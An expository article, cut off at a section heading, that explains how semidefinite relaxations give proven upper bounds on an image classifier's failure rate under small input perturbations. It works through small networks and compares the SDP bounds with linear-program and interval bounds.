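# Semidefinite relaxations for bounding a neural classifier's failure rate from above

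## Failure rates, attacks and certificates

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its failure rate is the probability that it assigns the wrong class. Testing can find and count failures, but it cannot prove that none exist, because nobody may have tried the input that causes one. Semidefinite relaxation, a method from mathematical optimisation, works on one input at a time and can prove that no change to it within a stated set makes the classifier fail. The share of inputs in a sample left without a proof is an upper bound on the sample's failure rate.

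### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A neural network computes its answer in layers. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f, which turn an input x into f(Ax + b). The usual activation in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Three ReLUs are enough to compute the larger of two numbers, because max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. Bollig then shows that a network with the same structure but less tidy weights computes a function with no obvious description, as trained networks do with far more units.

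The last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin is a wrong class's score minus the right class's score. If an image of a 3 scores 4.1 for "3" and 2.6 for "8", the margin for "8" is −1.5. A ten-class problem has nine such margins for each image, and the answer is right when all nine are negative. (Many papers use the opposite sign.)

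One requirement that can be stated precisely for an image classifier is that small changes to an image should not change its class. This is weaker than requiring every classification to be correct, but nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. The perturbation set contains the altered images that are allowed, usually all those whose pixels each lie within ε of the original (an ℓ∞ ball) or all those within a Euclidean distance ρ of it (an ℓ2 ball). On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change by a tenth of the range from black to white. The ball is a stand-in for real attacks. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, concede that many successful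 attacks make plainly visible changes, for which no well-defined mathematical model exists.

### Three failure rates

Ordinary error is the probability that the classifier misclassifies a freshly drawn input. Running the network once on each labelled test image gives the number of mistakes, and a standard statistical interval converts that count into a range for the error rate on the population the images came from. This doesn't require a semidefinite program.

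Robust error is the probability that a freshly drawn input has some misclassified point in its perturbation set. Sampling supplies the images, but evaluating each one requires determining whether any of its infinitely many neighbours is misclassified. The corners of the ball alone, where every pixel is raised or lowered as far as the ball allows, number 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶.

The third rate is the probability of failure when the input is random in a stated way, for example when uniform noise from the ball lands on a particular image. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write it as an integral. With p(x) the density of the random input and s(x) the largest margin, it is

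P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx,

the total probability of the region where the classifier fails. Suppose that one billionth of the ball around an image fools the network. Robust error counts that image as a failure, full stop, while the integral comes to 10⁻⁹.

Whether the failure rate or the worst case matters more depends on where the inputs come from. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy, since real inputs come from non-adversarial distributions. Webb and colleagues make a similar case with a self-driving car, whose manufacturer needs to know how often the vision system fails and can accept some small risk. This reasoning seems right for sensor noise, but a low failure rate does not protect against an attacker, who will search for the rare inputs that cause failures.

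Random sampling can estimate the third rate when failures are common, but rare failures require too many samples. If the true probability is one in a million, a million random draws contain no failure about 37% of the time. Webb and colleagues address this with multi-level splitting. They first estimate how often the margin exceeds some low level, then, among the samples that did, how often it exceeds a higher one, and so on up to zero, and they multiply the shares together. This method can estimate very small probabilities. But when it finds no violation, they describe the result as a statistical estimate and not a proof, so a proven upper bound on this rate also has to come from another method.

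### Attacks give a floor, certificates a ceiling

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an input inside the perturbation set, takes a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss, moves the result back into the set if it has left, and repeats. If it finds a misclassified input, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network once. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the search may have missed one. The share of images on which the attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the robust error of the test set.

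It is hard to know how far a lower bound is below the true failure rate, and the record is discouraging. Raghunathan and colleagues mention a defence that attackers broke within five days of its proposal, and seven defences from a single 2018 conference that one group of researchers broke.

For each wrong class, a certificate gives a proven upper bound on the worst margin anywhere in the perturbation set. If all of these bounds are negative, no attack within that set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Images without a certificate may or may not be vulnerable, so counting all of them as failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

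Raghunathan and colleagues computed both bounds for a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1. PGD fooled the network on 9% of the images, and the semidefinite certificate failed to clear 18%. So about 90 images certainly fail, about 820 certainly cannot, and some 90 remain open. The true robust error on those thousand images lies between 9% and 18%. (Going from the thousand images to all handwritten digits takes a confidence interval on top.)

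After the attack, the margin averaged −1.2 on the open cases, which have no certificate, and −4.5 on images with one. The paper suggests that a stronger attack might break many of the open cases. But the averages fit a loose certificate about equally well, because when an image's true worst margin is only just below zero, a slightly loose upper bound comes out positive and the image goes uncertified.

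### Why the exact worst case is out of reach

The gap would close if one could compute the true worst margin. In general this is intractable. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which every known algorithm can take exponential time. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true-or-false statements (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

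1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three holds and 0 if none does, and it needs a single ReLU. Add up the outputs for n clauses, and the network can reach the value n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which nobody has found.

The original NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, and the component meant to keep them near 0 or 1 let other values through. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, replaced it with one whose output is zero only at exactly 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the remaining problem is linear, and a linear program solves it in polynomial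 time. The difficulty is finding the right on/off pattern, since a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ of them, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

Simplifying the network in other ways doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is already hard with one layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) derives hardness for two-layer networks from a problem about cutting graphs, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it for networks only four neurons wide.

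These results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be easier to verify. The Reluplex program proved several properties of a family of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, because many of the ReLUs did not matter during the search. Still, a method with a predictable running time has to give up completeness. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier must use a search that is exponential in the worst case, while an incomplete one replaces the search with a polynomial-time relaxation.

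Semidefinite certificates are sound but incomplete. They never certify an input that can fail, but they may fail to certify a safe one. Certification therefore proves that an input is safe, but a lack of certification isn't evidence of a vulnerability. Soundness alone doesn't make a method useful, since a method that never certified anything would also be sound. On the four-layer network above, a relaxation built from linear constraints left 100% of the images uncertified, so its upper bound on the failure rate was correct but useless.

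### Relaxation, semidefinite programs and dual bounds

Relaxing a maximisation problem means allowing extra candidates, which makes the problem easier and can only raise its maximum. For example, suppose x and y must each be 0 or 1, and 2x + 2y ≤ 3. The largest possible x + y is 1. If x and y can instead take any value between 0 and 1, the maximum rises to 1.5. This bound is sound, so it proves that the sum cannot reach 2 in the original problem, but it is incomplete because it does not rule out 1.2, which is also impossible.

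Semidefinite relaxations use positive semidefinite matrices. A symmetric matrix X is positive semidefinite if vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently if it has no negative eigenvalue. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and a in the other two entries has eigenvalues 1 + a and 1 − a, so it is positive semidefinite exactly when −1 ≤ a ≤ 1. When a = 2, the vector v = (1, −1) gives vᵀXv = 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, so the matrix is not positive semidefinite. The set of positive semidefinite matrices is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two matrices in the set is also in the set.

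A semidefinite program (SDP) optimises a linear function of a matrix, subject to linear constraints on its entries and to the matrix being positive semidefinite. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. *Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996) describes such programs as much more general than linear programs but not much harder to solve.

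The best-known use of an SDP as a relaxation is for MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The smallest interesting graph is a triangle, where each corner i has a value xᵢ of +1 or −1 according to its group. An edge between corners i and j adds (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the count, which is 1 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. The true maximum is 2, because two of the three corners must share a group.

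The products xᵢxⱼ make the problem hard. The relaxation replaces each of them with an entry Xᵢⱼ of a 3 × 3 positive semidefinite matrix with ones on the diagonal. Every split gives such a matrix, but the relaxation also allows many matrices that come from no split. One of these has −1/2 in every off-diagonal entry. Each edge then contributes 3/4, for a total of 2.25, which is the maximum over all allowed matrices. Since a cut contains a whole number of edges, this bound proves that no split cuts more than two of the three.

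Duality gives a way to show, without trying every admissible matrix, that none does better. The objective is the sum of MᵢⱼXᵢⱼ, where M has 1/2 on its diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere. Each of the three constraints Xᵢᵢ = 1 gets the same multiplier y, chosen large enough that yI − M is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix. When two positive semidefinite matrices are multiplied entry by entry, the sum of the products is never negative. For yI − M and X, that sum is 3y minus the objective, so 3y is an upper bound on the objective.

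The largest eigenvalue of M is 0.75, so any y ≥ 0.75 is admissible. With y = 1 the bound is 3, which is true but uninformative. At y = 0.8 it is 2.4, which is low enough to rule out a cut of three edges, and at y = 0.75 it is 2.25, the best available. At y = 0.7 the condition fails, so 2.1 is not a proven bound. The case y = 0.8 is the useful one for certification because it shows that the bound holds for any admissible multipliers, even if they aren't optimal.

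In *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995), Goemans and Williamson used this relaxation to find good cuts. They randomly rounded the matrix to a split and showed that the resulting cut's value averages at least 0.87856 of the true maximum. *Triangles Improve 0.878 Approximation for Maxcut* (George, Louis and Paul, 2025) states that this ratio is the best possible for general graphs if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved hypothesis in complexity theory, holds. Certification uses only the relaxation's upper bound, so the rounding step is unnecessary.

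Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang brought this approach to neural networks in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Bounding the worst margin of a network with one hidden layer leads to a quadratic problem much like MAXCUT, and they relaxed it in the same way. They trained a network to keep the resulting bound small. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, PGD fooled this network on about 15% of the test images, and the certificate guaranteed that no attack of that size could fool it on more than 35%. The bound was mostly too high to be useful on networks trained without it in mind. Later that year they published the relaxation behind the 18% figure, which handles any number of layers and gave useful bounds on networks not trained for it.

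## Writing the worst case of a network as a semidefinite program

The two programs that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published in 2018 bound the same quantity, the largest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. The earlier one, the gradient program, bounds how steeply the margin can rise. The later one, the activation program, describes the value of every neuron. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through both by hand:

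y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

z₁ = max(0, y₁) and z₂ = max(0, y₂)

margin = z₁ + z₂ − 1

The clean input is (0, 0), where the margin is −1, and a perturbation can move each input by up to ε. If both ReLUs are on, z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is on, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2ε. So the true worst margin is 2ε − 1, and the classifier is safe for every ε below 0.5.

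### The gradient program

The worst case is easy to compute for a linear classifier. The margin f has the same gradient g everywhere, so the most damaging change moves each pixel by ε, up if its entry in g is positive and down if it is negative. This raises the margin by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

A neural network's gradient changes with the input, so its value at the clean input can be badly misleading about the effect of a perturbation. Suppose the small network's clean input has x₁ slightly below zero and x₂ = 0. Both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, but a perturbation of size ε can raise the margin by almost 2ε.

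Raghunathan and colleagues therefore add up the gradient along the whole line from the clean input x to the perturbed input x̃. The line never leaves the ball, so the largest gradient in the ball gives a bound:

f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max ‖∇f‖₁, with the maximum over the ball.

In a network with one hidden layer, the margin is f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx), where W holds the hidden layer's weights, σ is the activation function and v is the wrong class's output weights minus the right class's. By the chain rule the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s, where s lists the slopes of the m hidden neurons at that input. A ReLU has slope 0 or 1. The gradient program allows every combination of slopes between 0 and 1, including those that no input in the ball produces, and this is its first loss of precision. In exchange, the input drops out of the problem. Since ‖g‖₁ is the largest value of tᵀg over vectors t with entries between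 −1 and 1, what remains is to find

max tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s, with each sᵢ in [0, 1] and each tⱼ in [−1, 1].

For the small network, the gradient is (s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂). The absolute values of its entries add up to twice the larger slope, so the maximum of this sum is 2, and the slope argument gives a tight bound of 2ε − 1 on the margin.

With hundreds of neurons nobody can read off the maximum like this, but the objective multiplies unknowns by unknowns, so the MAXCUT relaxation applies. Substituting s = (1 + r)/2 gives slopes r that run from −1 to 1, and the objective becomes

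½ (tᵀWᵀv + tᵀWᵀdiag(v)r).

Stack 1, t and r into one vector q, and every term is a multiple of a product of two entries of q. Those products are the entries of the matrix qqᵀ. The relaxation replaces qqᵀ by any positive semidefinite matrix P with diagonal entries of at most 1, which gives

f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩.

The brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. M contains Wᵀv where 1 meets t, Wᵀdiag(v) where t meets r, the transposes of both in the mirrored positions, and zeros elsewhere. (The matrix printed in the 2018 paper attaches the linear term to the slopes instead of to t. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, give the same program with the term in its proper place.)

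To solve this for the small network, it helps to know that any positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products. It can be written as VVᵀ, so the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of rows i and j of V. In qqᵀ the entries come from multiplying numbers. In P they come from multiplying vectors, here a unit vector e in place of the 1 and vectors t₁, t₂, r₁ and r₂ of length at most 1. The objective is

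½ (2t₁·e + t₁·(r₁ + r₂) + t₂·(r₁ − r₂)).

The objective is largest when r₁ and r₂ lie at 45° on either side of e. Their sum then points along e, their difference is perpendicular to e, and both have length √2. With t₁ along e and t₂ along the difference, the objective is ½(2 + √2 + √2) = 1 + √2. So the relaxation bounds the gradient by about 2.414, while the true maximum is 2.

Wang and colleagues bound this kind of loss using Grothendieck's inequality, which concerns sums of the form ΣAᵢⱼaᵢbⱼ, where every aᵢ and bⱼ is +1 or −1. Replacing the signs with unit vectors of any dimension raises the largest possible sum by at most a constant factor, which is not known exactly but is below 1.783. The gradient program makes this replacement, so its estimate of the gradient term is never more than 1.783 times the true maximum of the quadratic problem. Computing that maximum exactly is hard, and even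 a method for getting arbitrarily close to it in polynomial time would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every NP-complete problem.

In practice the loss can be much smaller. Wang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with 8 and 16 hidden neurons, few enough to try every on/off pattern. The exact maxima were 134.76 and 175.24, and the semidefinite values were 142.19 and 185.18, about 5.5% higher. The exact value for 256 neurons is unknown, but the program gave 425 and the largest gradient found by sampling was 307. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, the crudest method, gave 2,697.

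This guarantee covers the quadratic problem, but the optimum of that problem can be far from the true worst margin. For example, if a single ReLU's input stays between −3ε and −ε, its output is 0 throughout the ball, but the gradient program, whose slopes don't depend on the input, still allows a slope of 1 and bounds the output by ε. The advantage of this independence is that the semidefinite part depends only on the weights, so one program per pair of classes serves every image, and a ten-class problem needs 45 programs in all.

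The method is also limited to networks with one hidden layer. With two, each entry of the gradient contains products of slopes from both layers. The objective multiplies these products by t, so it is cubic and doesn't fit in a table of pairwise products. Handling deeper networks required a different description of the worst case.

### The activation program

The activation program leaves gradients aside and describes the ReLU directly. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the observation that z = max(0, y) holds exactly when

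z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0.

The equation forces z to equal either 0 or y, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. An input's range can also be written as a quadratic inequality. x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. For an input between −ε and ε, this is x² ≤ ε².

With these replacements, finding the worst margin means maximising a linear function of the activations under linear and quadratic constraints. Nothing has been relaxed yet, so the problem is as hard as before.

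The next step is called lifting. Stack 1, the inputs and the activations into a vector v, which for the small network is (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂), and let P = vvᵀ. This 5 × 5 matrix contains every input and activation (in the row that belongs to the 1) and every product of two of them. Write P[x₁z₁] for the entry where x₁ meets z₁, and P[x₁] for the entry where x₁ meets 1. All the constraints are now linear in the entries of P:

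| Constraint on the numbers | Constraint on the matrix |
|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 | P[z₁] ≥ 0 |
| z₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ | P[z₁] ≥ P[x₁] + P[x₂] |
| z₁² = z₁(x₁ + x₂) | P[z₁²] = P[x₁z₁] + P[x₂z₁] |
| x₁² ≤ ε² | P[x₁²] ≤ ε² |
| P = vvᵀ | P[1] = 1, P positive semidefinite, P of rank one |

The constraints for x₂ and z₂ are the same, with x₁ − x₂ in place of x₁ + x₂. The only remaining difficulty is the last row. A positive semidefinite matrix equals vvᵀ for some vector v only if it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. Rank-one matrices do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them usually has rank two. The relaxation drops the rank condition and keeps the other constraints.

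The remaining problem is a semidefinite program whose maximum is an upper bound on the true worst margin. If the optimal P has rank one, it describes a real input and the bound is exact.

### The geometry behind P

As in the gradient program, the entries of P are dot products of vectors. A unit vector e represents the constant 1, and every input and activation has its own vector. The entry P[z] is the dot product z·e, which is the height of z if e points straight up, and P[z²] is the squared length of z. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, describes the rank condition geometrically. Rank one means that all the vectors lie on a single line, and the relaxation lets them point in any direction.

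The ReLU equation also has a simple picture. Since z·(z − y) = 0, the vector z is perpendicular to z − y, and an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle. So z lies on the sphere that has the line from the origin to y as its diameter. The two inequalities keep the part of that sphere whose height is at least 0 and at least the height of y. (Zhang writes the equation as an inequality, z² ≤ zy, which fills the sphere in and gives a solid cap.)

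The sphere has its centre at y/2 and a radius of half the length of y, so the greatest height that z can reach is

½ (height of y + length of y).

For a number y, the ReLU is ½(y + |y|). The relaxation applies the same formula to the height of a vector y, but replaces the absolute value of the height with the vector's length. The length is never less than the absolute value of the height, so the relaxed output is never too small. It is exact when y points straight up or down, and the excess grows as y leans to the side. The vector can lean because the input constraint limits the length of x but not its direction.

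For the small network this formula nearly solves the program. The objective z₁ + z₂ becomes the height of z₁ plus the height of z₂, which is at most

height of x₁ + ½ (length of y₁ + length of y₂),

because the heights of y₁ and y₂ add up to twice the height of x₁. The height of x₁ is at most ε. The vectors y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ are the two diagonals of a parallelogram with sides x₁ and x₂. The squares of the diagonals add up to twice the sum of the squared sides, or at most 4ε². Two numbers whose squares add up to 4ε² have a sum of at most 2√2 ε. The bound is therefore ε + √2 ε, or about 2.414ε.

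An arrangement that reaches it has x₁ pointing straight up and x₂ pointing sideways, both with length ε:

| Vector | Height | Sideways part | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ε | 0 | ε |
| x₂ | 0 | ε | ε |
| y₁ = x₁ + x₂ | ε | ε | 1.414ε |
| y₂ = x₁ − x₂ | ε | −ε | 1.414ε |
| z₁ | 1.207ε | 0.5ε | 1.307ε |
| z₂ | 1.207ε | −0.5ε | 1.307ε |

The ReLU equation holds here, because the squared length of z₁ is 1.707ε² and z₁·x₁ + z₁·x₂ = 1.207ε² + 0.5ε² = 1.707ε².

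This P doesn't correspond to any input, because its entry for x₂ is 0 while its entry for x₂² is ε². An equal mixture of the inputs (ε, ε) and (ε, −ε) has the same two entries. Mixtures alone would not loosen the bound, because the objective is linear, so a mixture's value is an average of values the network attains and cannot exceed 2ε. But the optimal P is not a mixture of any inputs. It has P[z₁z₂] = 1.207ε², whereas z₁z₂ is zero at each of those two inputs because one of the ReLUs is off.

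The gradient program also gives (1 + √2)ε on this network, but the two programs' bounds do not always agree. For the ReLU whose input stays between −3ε and −ε, the gradient program's bound is ε. The activation program's bound is 0.125ε, because it accounts for where the ball lies.

### What the linear program leaves out

The LP relaxation treats each ReLU by itself. It first finds the lowest and highest values s and t that the ReLU's input can take. It then draws the straight line from (s, max(0, s)) to (t, max(0, t)) and allows every output between the ReLU's graph and that line. In the small network both y₁ and y₂ range from −2ε to 2ε, so the line is ½(y + 2ε). Adding the two lines gives

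z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½(y₁ + 2ε) + ½(y₂ + 2ε) = x₁ + 2ε ≤ 3ε,

and the LP reaches this value at x₁ = ε, x₂ = 0, with both outputs at 1.5ε.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method of all, keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. It limits each output to 2ε and their sum to 4ε. Subtracting 1 turns each of these figures into an upper bound on the margin:

| Method | Upper bound on z₁ + z₂ | Certifies the classifier for ε below |
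|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2ε | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite program | 2.414ε | 0.414 |
| Linear program | 3ε | 0.333 |
| Interval arithmetic | 4ε | 0.25 |

At ε = 0.4 the true worst margin is −0.2. The SDP's upper bound of −0.034 is low enough for a certificate, but the LP's upper bound of +0.2 is not.

The difference comes from how each relaxation replaces |y| in the exact ReLU, ½(y + |y|). The SDP replaces it with the length of a vector, and the LP replaces it with the constant 2ε, the largest value |y| can take in the ball. That constant is correct for each neuron separately, but |y₁| and |y₂| can't both be 2ε at once, because |y₁| is that large only in two corners of the square, where y₂ is zero. The LP has no constraint that links the two neurons once the input is fixed. In the SDP, the same vectors x₁ and x₂ determine both lengths, and by the parallelogram rule, one diagonal must shrink when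 the other grows.

Raghunathan and colleagues plot this effect at the input (ε/2, ε/2), where the true outputs are z₁ = ε and z₂ = 0. At that input, the LP allows z₁ to reach 1.5ε and z₂ to reach ε at the same time. The SDP has the same maximum for z₁, but z₁ can reach it only when z₂ is zero, and z₂ can reach its maximum of 0.866ε only when z₁ is ε. The largest possible sum z₁ + z₂ is 2.5ε in the LP and 1.914ε in the SDP. The true sum is ε, so coupling the neurons removes only part of the excess.

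For a single ReLU, however, no convex relaxation can be tighter than the LP, whose region is a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. The SDP's upper limit passes through the same two end points as the LP's but curves above the straight line between them. For an input y between −1 and 3, the SDP allows an output of up to ½(y + √(2y + 3)). At y = 1 the true output is 1, the LP allows up to 1.5 and the SDP allows up to 1.618. When the input range is symmetric around zero, as in the small network, the SDP's curve becomes the LP's straight line, and both relaxations give the same region for each neuron taken alone.

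The LP has its largest advantage over the SDP on ReLUs whose input is always negative or always positive within the ball. Such a ReLU is linear there, so the LP treats it exactly. The SDP does not, as shown by its bound of 0.125ε for a ReLU that is always off. The LP does poorly on unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign within the perturbation set. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks with 500 hidden neurons each. On a typical input, about 20% of the neurons were unstable in the network trained to keep the LP bound small, and about 75% were unstable in the network trained with the gradient program. The LP gave useful certificates only for the first network.

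Each relaxation excludes points that the other allows, so combining their constraints gives a tighter bound than either gives alone but makes the program larger.

### How the gap grows with size

The small network's LP bound is only about 24% above its SDP bound, but in larger networks the ratio of the two can grow without limit. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for a network with random weights. It has d inputs between −1 and 1 and m hidden ReLUs, each weight is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the objective is the sum of the m ReLU outputs. The LP bound is then at least md/2, while the SDP bound is, with probability close to one, at most a constant times (m√d + d√m).

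Each ReLU's input ranges from −d to d, because all d inputs can match the signs of its weights. At x = 0 the LP therefore allows each output to be d/2, so the m outputs can add up to md/2.

The proof in the paper bounds the SDP with matrix norms, and in terms of the vectors the argument has three steps:

1. Each output vector zᵢ lies on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to yᵢ, so it is no longer than yᵢ. The objective is then at most the sum of the lengths of the yᵢ.
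2. The yᵢ come from the input vectors through the weight matrix W. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The squared lengths of the yᵢ then add up to at most ‖W‖² times the sum of the squared lengths of the xⱼ, which is at most d.
3. If the squares of m numbers add up to ‖W‖²d, the numbers themselves add up to at most √m · √d · ‖W‖.

A random sign matrix stretches no vector by a factor much larger than √m + √d, because its rows point in unrelated directions. The product √m · √d · (√m + √d) equals m√d + d√m. On the two-neuron network, the same argument gives 2.83ε, which is above the SDP's actual value of 2.41ε and below the LP's 3ε.

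With m = d = 100, the LP value is at least 5,000 and the SDP value is at most about 2,000. When m and d are equal, the ratio of the LP value to the SDP value grows like √d.

The paper states the SDP's growth rate as exact, but its proof gives only the upper bound. Two inputs give a matching lower bound. At a random corner of the cube, each ReLU receives a value of typical size √d, and the outputs add up to about 0.4m√d. Setting each coordinate to the sign of the sum of its weights gives at least about 0.8d√m. The true maximum is at least as large as both, and the SDP value is at least as large as the true maximum. So for random weights the SDP is off by at most a constant factor, while the LP is off by a factor that grows with the network.

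Trained weights are not random, and the gap depends on how the rows of W relate to one another. If all the weights were +1, every ReLU would reach d at the same input, and the LP, the SDP and the true maximum would all equal md. The SDP gives a tighter bound than the LP when no single input maximizes every neuron, because the LP still adds up their separate maxima.

The ℓ2 ball creates this kind of conflict because moving one pixel further leaves less distance for the others. Only the input constraint of the activation program has to change for the ℓ2 ball. For a clean input x̄, it becomes Σⱼ(P[xⱼ²] − 2x̄ⱼP[xⱼ] + x̄ⱼ²) ≤ ρ². On the small network with a ball of radius ρ, the SDP gives 2ρ, which is exact, while an LP that takes its neuron ranges from the square around the ball gives 3ρ.

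In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the looseness of per-neuron bounds on an ℓ2 ball to the use of a box that encloses the ball. In n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a method that uses the box in effect guards against much larger perturbations. As an example, they bound ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) from above on the unit disc by ½(x₁ + x₂) + h. A per-neuron method needs h = 1, whereas a bound derived from the semidefinite relaxation needs only h = 0.707. This lowers the bound's maximum over the disc from 1.707 to 1.414, which is the true maximum of the sum. For one layer of n ReLUs and a ball centred at zero, they prove that the relaxation can reduce h by a factor of up to √n, and that no smaller h would be valid for the same slopes.

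### Several layers and intermediate bounds

The activation program extends to any number of layers. The vector v holds 1, the inputs and the activations of every hidden layer, and each layer's ReLU constraints relate its activations to the previous layer's. The objective applies the difference between the wrong class's output weights and the right class's (wrong minus right) to the entries of P for the last hidden layer.

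Deeper layers need one addition. The relaxed output of a ReLU exceeds the true one when the vector y is long compared with its height, and from the second hidden layer on, y is a combination of activation vectors from the layer before. The program therefore has to keep those activation vectors short. It does so with the constraint that it already uses for the inputs. If an activation z lies between l and u, then

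P[z²] ≤ (l + u)P[z] − lu.

This constraint keeps a ReLU that is off from affecting the next layer. With l = 0 it reads P[z²] ≤ uP[z], so if P[z] is 0, the vector z has length zero and adds nothing to the next layer. Without the constraint, P[z] could be 0 while z still had considerable length in other directions, and that length would contribute to the next layer's output.

The limits l and u are the intermediate bounds, and they must be known before the program runs. Raghunathan and colleagues compute them by interval arithmetic, one layer at a time. They find the highest value a neuron's input can take by multiplying each positive weight by the upper limit of the activation it applies to and each negative weight by the lower limit, then adding the products and the bias. Swapping the two limits gives the lowest value. These results apply before the ReLU, so any negative limit must be raised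 to zero before it enters the constraint. Otherwise, for a neuron with limits of −3 and −1, the constraint would exclude the only possible activation, 0, and the bound could come out too low.

Interval arithmetic does not account for conflicts between neurons, as the 4ε in the small example shows, so its limits become looser with depth. Raghunathan and colleagues still found these rough limits sufficient for good certificates. Without the intermediate constraints, however, the program failed to certify more than 90% of the images. Better ways of computing the limits and further constraints on P can tighten the bound considerably.

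For the four-layer MNIST network, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, v has 1,135 entries and P has 644,680 distinct entries. The ranges depend on the image, so each image needs its own nine programs, one for each wrong class. A test set of 10,000 images therefore needs 90,000 programs, whereas the gradient version uses the same 45 for the whole test set.

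## Getting a valid bound from an inexact solution

A solver for the activation program starts from some matrix P and moves to better ones until the improvements become small. If it stops early, its last matrix gives a value below the program's maximum, which is too low to serve as an upper bound. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.6, the true worst margin is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the classifier can fail, and the program's exact maximum is about 0.449. A solver that stopped at a matrix with z₁ + z₂ = 0.9 would report a margin of −0.1. Using that as an upper bound would wrongly certify the classifier.

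Running the solver for longer shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. The most accurate solvers are interior-point methods, which approach the optimum from inside the set of admissible matrices. According to *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025), the matrix that such a solver returns usually has slightly negative eigenvalues and slightly violates the linear constraints. That matrix is not admissible, so its value can be too high or too low. Proving an upper bound requires approaching the maximum from above, as the dual does.

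### Deriving the dual bound

Write each constraint on the inputs and activations as an expression that is either zero or non-negative at every real case. Call the first kind h and the second kind g. The ReLU equation gives an h, and an input's range gives a g. Give every h a multiplier μ of either sign and every g a multiplier λ ≥ 0, and add everything to the objective:

L = objective + Σ μₖhₖ + Σ λⱼgⱼ.

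This sum is the Lagrangian L. For any input in the perturbation set and the activations the network computes from it, the h terms are zero and the g terms are at least zero, so L is at least as large as the objective. The largest value of L over all x and z, whether or not they satisfy the constraints, is therefore an upper bound on the objective.

Finding that value is much easier than solving the original problem, because L is quadratic and x and z are now unconstrained. A number γ is a valid bound if γ − L is never negative. With v = (1, x, z), this difference equals vᵀSv, where S is a symmetric matrix whose entries depend linearly on γ and the multipliers. The difference is never negative exactly when S is positive semidefinite. Multipliers are admissible if the λs are non-negative and some γ makes S positive semidefinite. The dual program is to find the lowest such γ over all admissible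 multipliers, and it is also an SDP.

As in the triangle example, the products of matching entries of S and P add up to at least zero, so γ is never below the activation program's maximum either. This is called weak duality.

### A certificate to check by hand

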